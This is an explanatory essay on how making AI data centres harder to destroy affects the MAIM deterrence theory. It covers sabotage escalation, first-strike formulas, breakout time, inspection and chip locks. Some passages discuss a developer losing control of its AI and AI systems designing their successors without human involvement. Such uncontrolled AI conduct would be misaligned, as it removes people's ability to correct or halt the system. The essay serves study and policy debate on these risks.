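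Just Security describes three ways an army can reduce the danger to civilian services. It can stay out of civilian data centres altogether, as South Korea does with its military data centre. When North Korea attacked that centre in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. An army can also rent from a commercial company but keep its work in separate buildings, such as the self-contained modular data centres that Amazon supplies to the Pentagon. If it has to share a building, it can avoid buildings that serve hospitals or banks.

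Article 58 requires armies to separate military from civilian computing only as far as is feasible, and they can argue that it isn't feasible. Israel says that commercial clouds give it advanced AI chips and storage that its own data centres could not provide. That argument will be easier to make as compute becomes scarcer.

The UAE's redesign could help on this point, because putting military data inside mountains would separate it from the civilian cloud as well as protect it from missiles. The first phase of the campus, however, is being built near an air base that hosts American troops. Being close to a military target does not make a data centre a lawful target, but a missile aimed at the base could still hit the campus.

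## What harder-to-destroy compute does to deterrence

Governments and companies are trying to make data centres harder to destroy. But one prominent theory of how rival powers might avoid an AI disaster requires data centres to stay vulnerable, so that each side can disable the other's AI projects.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out this theory in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that also argues against building underground. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They are worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that had it alone might quickly develop weapons no rival could resist, or might lose control of it. Either outcome would threaten other states' survival, so those states would sabotage the project before it got that far. A developer that expected this would hold back.

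The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. But *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, points out that nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of revenge, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping the project before it succeeds.

### The four premises

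MAIM deters a developer only if four things are true:

1. Rivals can see a threatening project in time.
2. They can disable it.
3. They are willing to do so, despite the risk of war.
4. The developer knows this and would rather hold back than be attacked.

In an example with invented numbers, each of the first three has a 90 per cent chance of being true, so rivals have a 73 per cent chance of stopping the project (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the developer would gain 100 from success and lose 60 from an attack, it should hold back whenever the chance of being stopped is above 100/(100 + 60), or 62.5 per cent, as it is here. If dispersal cuts the rivals' chance of disabling the project from 90 to 50 per cent, their overall chance of stopping it falls to about 41 per cent, and the developer goes ahead.

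Some critics think the threat is too weak even without dispersal. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, objected that a developer who gives up loses the project just as surely as one who is attacked. In the example, if an attack causes a loss of only 10, rivals need a 91 per cent chance of stopping the project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even when a developer won't give up, sabotage can slow the project and steer the developer away from the most dangerous methods, above all "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement.

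### From espionage to strikes

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to start with quiet methods and turn to violent ones only if those fail.

| Step | What the rival does | What dispersal and movement change |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out what the project is doing | Little, and more sites and staff give spies more openings |
| Covert sabotage | Uses insiders or hackers to spoil training unnoticed | Little if the sites share software |
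| Open cyberattack | Disables cooling systems or nearby power plants | Something, if each site has its own utilities and controls |
| Strikes | Destroys data centres with missiles or drones | The most |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens other things the developer's country values | Nothing |

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states tell each other what would trigger each step of escalation, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection, so that the threat of sabotage doesn't cause a war by accident. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid hardening AI projects in ways rivals could see as a drastic escalation. MAIM therefore treats some of the weaknesses that owners want to remove as useful to peace.

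### Finding and disabling a dispersed project

A rival can easily find a large data centre, but it also has to know what the computers there are doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that chips and data centres are poor signs of how close a state is to superintelligence. If the dangerous work could be at any of ten similar sites, the rival must find out which one or attack all ten.

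Deterrence also depends on how much compute a project needs. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think a huge training run would be relatively easy to sabotage. But if a little extra training could make an existing model dangerous, rivals might get no warning. Such small jobs are also the easiest to move to another site.

Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that the threat of physical attack is credible even now. He says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from early 2026, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A rival might not need to hit that many, since it only has to delay the project. The record for compute at a single site has doubled every ten months. If a developer's compute grows at that rate both before and after an attack, losing half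 of it would set the developer back ten months, and losing 90 per cent would set it back 33. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, so one strike would probably not be enough.

More sites also make a wider war more likely. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. They think a state might take the risk if the other side's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Five strikes on remote campuses might look like a limited operation, but fifty, some on office buildings in cities or in third countries, would look like the start of a general war.

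A rival might be readier to attack uncrewed compute at sea than a data centre in Tennessee. Sinking a drifting node would kill nobody, and China and Iran have seized uncrewed American craft without starting a war. The rival would have to sink a great many nodes, though.

### What stays open to attack

Dispersal gives the least protection against the covert methods that MAIM starts with, because the sites in a training run usually share software. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. An owner with spare chips could outlast a short blockade, but would have needed to obtain more chips beforehand.

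Clancy and Naugle warn that rivals could also use information campaigns to inflame existing local opposition to data centres and to the power and water projects that serve them. Dispersal could make this interference easier, because a company that wants 40 sites has to win over far more communities than a company that wants one.

MAIM could therefore survive without its most violent option, but in a weaker form. Quiet sabotage depends on flaws that the defender can repair once it notices them. Barnett and Scher ask whether rivals could keep up the sabotage, since each method may work only once.

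### Whether a failed first strike is a deterrent

Mazarr wants to replace MAIM with a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which each side would promise not to attack the other's AI projects and would hide, disperse, harden and defend its own. He argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could gain by striking first, not because each was constantly ready to strike, and that MAIM gets this lesson backwards. Under MAIM, he fears, each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and might start a war over a misreading.

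*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND proposal, also favours making AI infrastructure more resilient. It aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

A formula for the nuclear case in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to test the comparison. A state gains from striking first only if success is worth more to it than:

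V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

Here π is the chance that the strike works, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the loss from striking. The formula treats waiting as safe, which is reasonable if both sides have missiles that would survive an attack. But the paper argues that waiting is not safe in a race to superintelligence, because the winner would dominate the loser. Subtracting W, the expected loss from waiting, from the top of the fraction accounts for this. The table uses invented values of 10 for I and 1,000 for D.

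| Chance that the strike works (π) | Threshold if waiting is safe (W = 0) | Threshold if waiting costs 400 (W = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 122 | Below zero, so striking always pays |
| 50% | 1,020 | 220 |
| 10% | 9,100 | 5,100 |

Dispersal lowers π, so it discourages a first strike in both columns, as Mazarr expects. But fear of what the other side is building can cancel much of the benefit. At 50 per cent, that fear cuts the threshold from 1,020 to 220.

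Data centres that can survive an attack don't keep the peace in the same way as nuclear missiles that can. A country can deter an attack by threatening to retaliate with its surviving missiles, whereas a surviving data centre lets it continue the work that frightened the attacker. Surviving compute helps to keep the peace mainly if it makes each side confident that it won't fall far behind.

The formula also understates the risk to the attacker. Destroying data centres would leave the victim's nuclear weapons intact, so the victim could retaliate even after a successful strike. If retaliation were certain, the top-row threshold for the case where waiting is safe would rise from 122 to 1,122. Two nuclear powers may therefore already have good reason not to attack each other's data centres, however exposed they are.

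Much of the disagreement is about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small, uneven steps, with no single moment at which one side could impose its will, which makes W small. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months to years between the start of intelligence recursion and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act but also much to fear. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that experts differ dramatically over how likely a preventive war is. They put Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high extreme, and the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash at the low extreme with *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

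### How protection could make things worse

The years in which a state is still dispersing its compute may be the most dangerous. For example, a rival that values stopping a project at 500 and thinks waiting is safe would gain from a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success, because the threshold for striking is then 122. Once dispersal has cut that chance to 50 per cent, the threshold rises to 1,020 and a strike is no longer worthwhile. A rival that sees the new sites being built therefore has a reason to strike before they are finished.

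Spare data centres built for protection can also look like an attempt to race ahead in AI. An owner can train models on the spare capacity until war comes, and a rival cannot tell from satellite images whether the extra sites are a reserve. The owner may also take more risks once it fears sabotage less.

Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secret AI race with heavily hardened facilities would invite panic. They think countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer war if they had no hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Dispersal makes only disruption harder. Theft is an option for strong countries too. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the United States prepare to steal or copy China's technology if China reaches human-level AI first.

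The same report recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the report as a call for military strikes. This overstates the published recommendation, but if Chinese officials read the report the same way, they would have one more reason to protect their sites.

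Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state reveals hostile intentions if it hardens its AI projects and refuses to negotiate. The 2026 attacks have made hardening weaker evidence of hostility. Suppose one state in five is hostile, and 80 per cent of hostile states harden their data centres but only 10 per cent of peaceful ones do. A state that hardens then has a 67 per cent chance of being hostile. If fear of drones leads 70 per cent of peaceful states to harden too, that chance falls to 22 per cent.

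The risk of losing control of an AI is harder to answer. If a developer lost control of its AI, a rival could protect everyone, including the developer's own citizens, by shutting down the project. Dispersal weakens this outside check, and a promise not to attack other countries does not replace it. How much protection is lost depends on whether the rival would notice the danger in time, which Arnold and Mazarr both have reason to doubt.

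### Promises and punishments

A state that makes its compute harder to destroy could also try to make itself less frightening to rivals. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Convincing them would reduce W in the formula.

A promise by the United States not to abuse overwhelming power is hard to make credible, because a state with such power may face few consequences for breaking a promise that would be damaging to break today, and because governments change. Patell and Guest think a promise could still work if rivals are unsure whether such power is possible or whether the United States would abuse it. The promise would then only have to reassure rivals enough to make war look like the worse choice.

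Governments can also protect data centres by threatening to punish attackers. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (July 2026), draws on consultations with more than 20 experts, who ranked a national AI deterrence strategy as the top priority in AI security. Under this strategy, the United States would decide in advance how to respond to the theft of model weights or attacks on AI infrastructure, for example with sanctions. The detailed plan would be mostly secret, with a shorter and vaguer public version.

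This is almost the reverse of MAIM, which relies on states being free to sabotage a dangerous project. American strategists would have to decide whether China should expect punishment for sabotaging a project that Washington might consider intolerable if it were Chinese. Gekker and colleagues also warn that naming certain assets as strategic could draw attention to both their value and their weakness. Dispersal avoids that problem if no single site is important enough to name.

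### Hiding from missiles and from inspectors

Arms control requires much of the same visibility as MAIM. Barnett and Scher, whose institute favours an international halt to frontier AI, say rivals must be able to detect and stop a forbidden project within its "breakout time". This is how long a state needs to get past the permitted level in secret. If breakout takes 12 months, and rivals need four months to detect the project and three to respond, they have five months to spare. If hidden and scattered sites double both delays, rivals need 14 months and are two months too late.

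States could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres or chip factories, just as navies destroyed ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Barnett and Scher also suggest an early ban on putting data centres in bunkers or submarines. They note that any system based on sabotage needs security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see in and interfere. It is hard to see how a company could build such security.

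Declaring data centres but protecting them well would resolve part of the conflict between inspection and protection. A state could give inspectors a full list of its sites and let them check the chips, while relying on distance, thick walls and air defence to deter or withstand an attack. Much of the benefit of dispersal would remain even if an attacker knew every address. American and Russian inspectors have counted missile submarines in port without either country having to reveal where its submarines were at sea.

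Operators of moving compute could apply the same principle by reporting its position late. A node drifting at 3.3 kilometres per hour could be up to 79 kilometres from where it was a day earlier, somewhere in an area of almost 20,000 square kilometres. A day-old report would help an inspector account for the node but would be little use for aiming a missile. The node's transmissions might still reveal where it is.

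Inspectors would have to be confident that no small site was missing from the list. They might also pass on what they learned about a site's defences. And if they found a violation at a well-protected site, their governments might be unable to stop it. Sanctions or a chip embargo might be enough of a threat to uphold a treaty, but MAIM needs some way to halt the machines.

Barnett and Scher ask what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would look like. One possibility is a chip lock like those an owner might use against seizure, but one that disables the chips unless both governments keep renewing permission. A rival could then halt a project without attacking it. But a government that feared war would be very unlikely to accept this, because the enemy could shut down every site as soon as fighting began.
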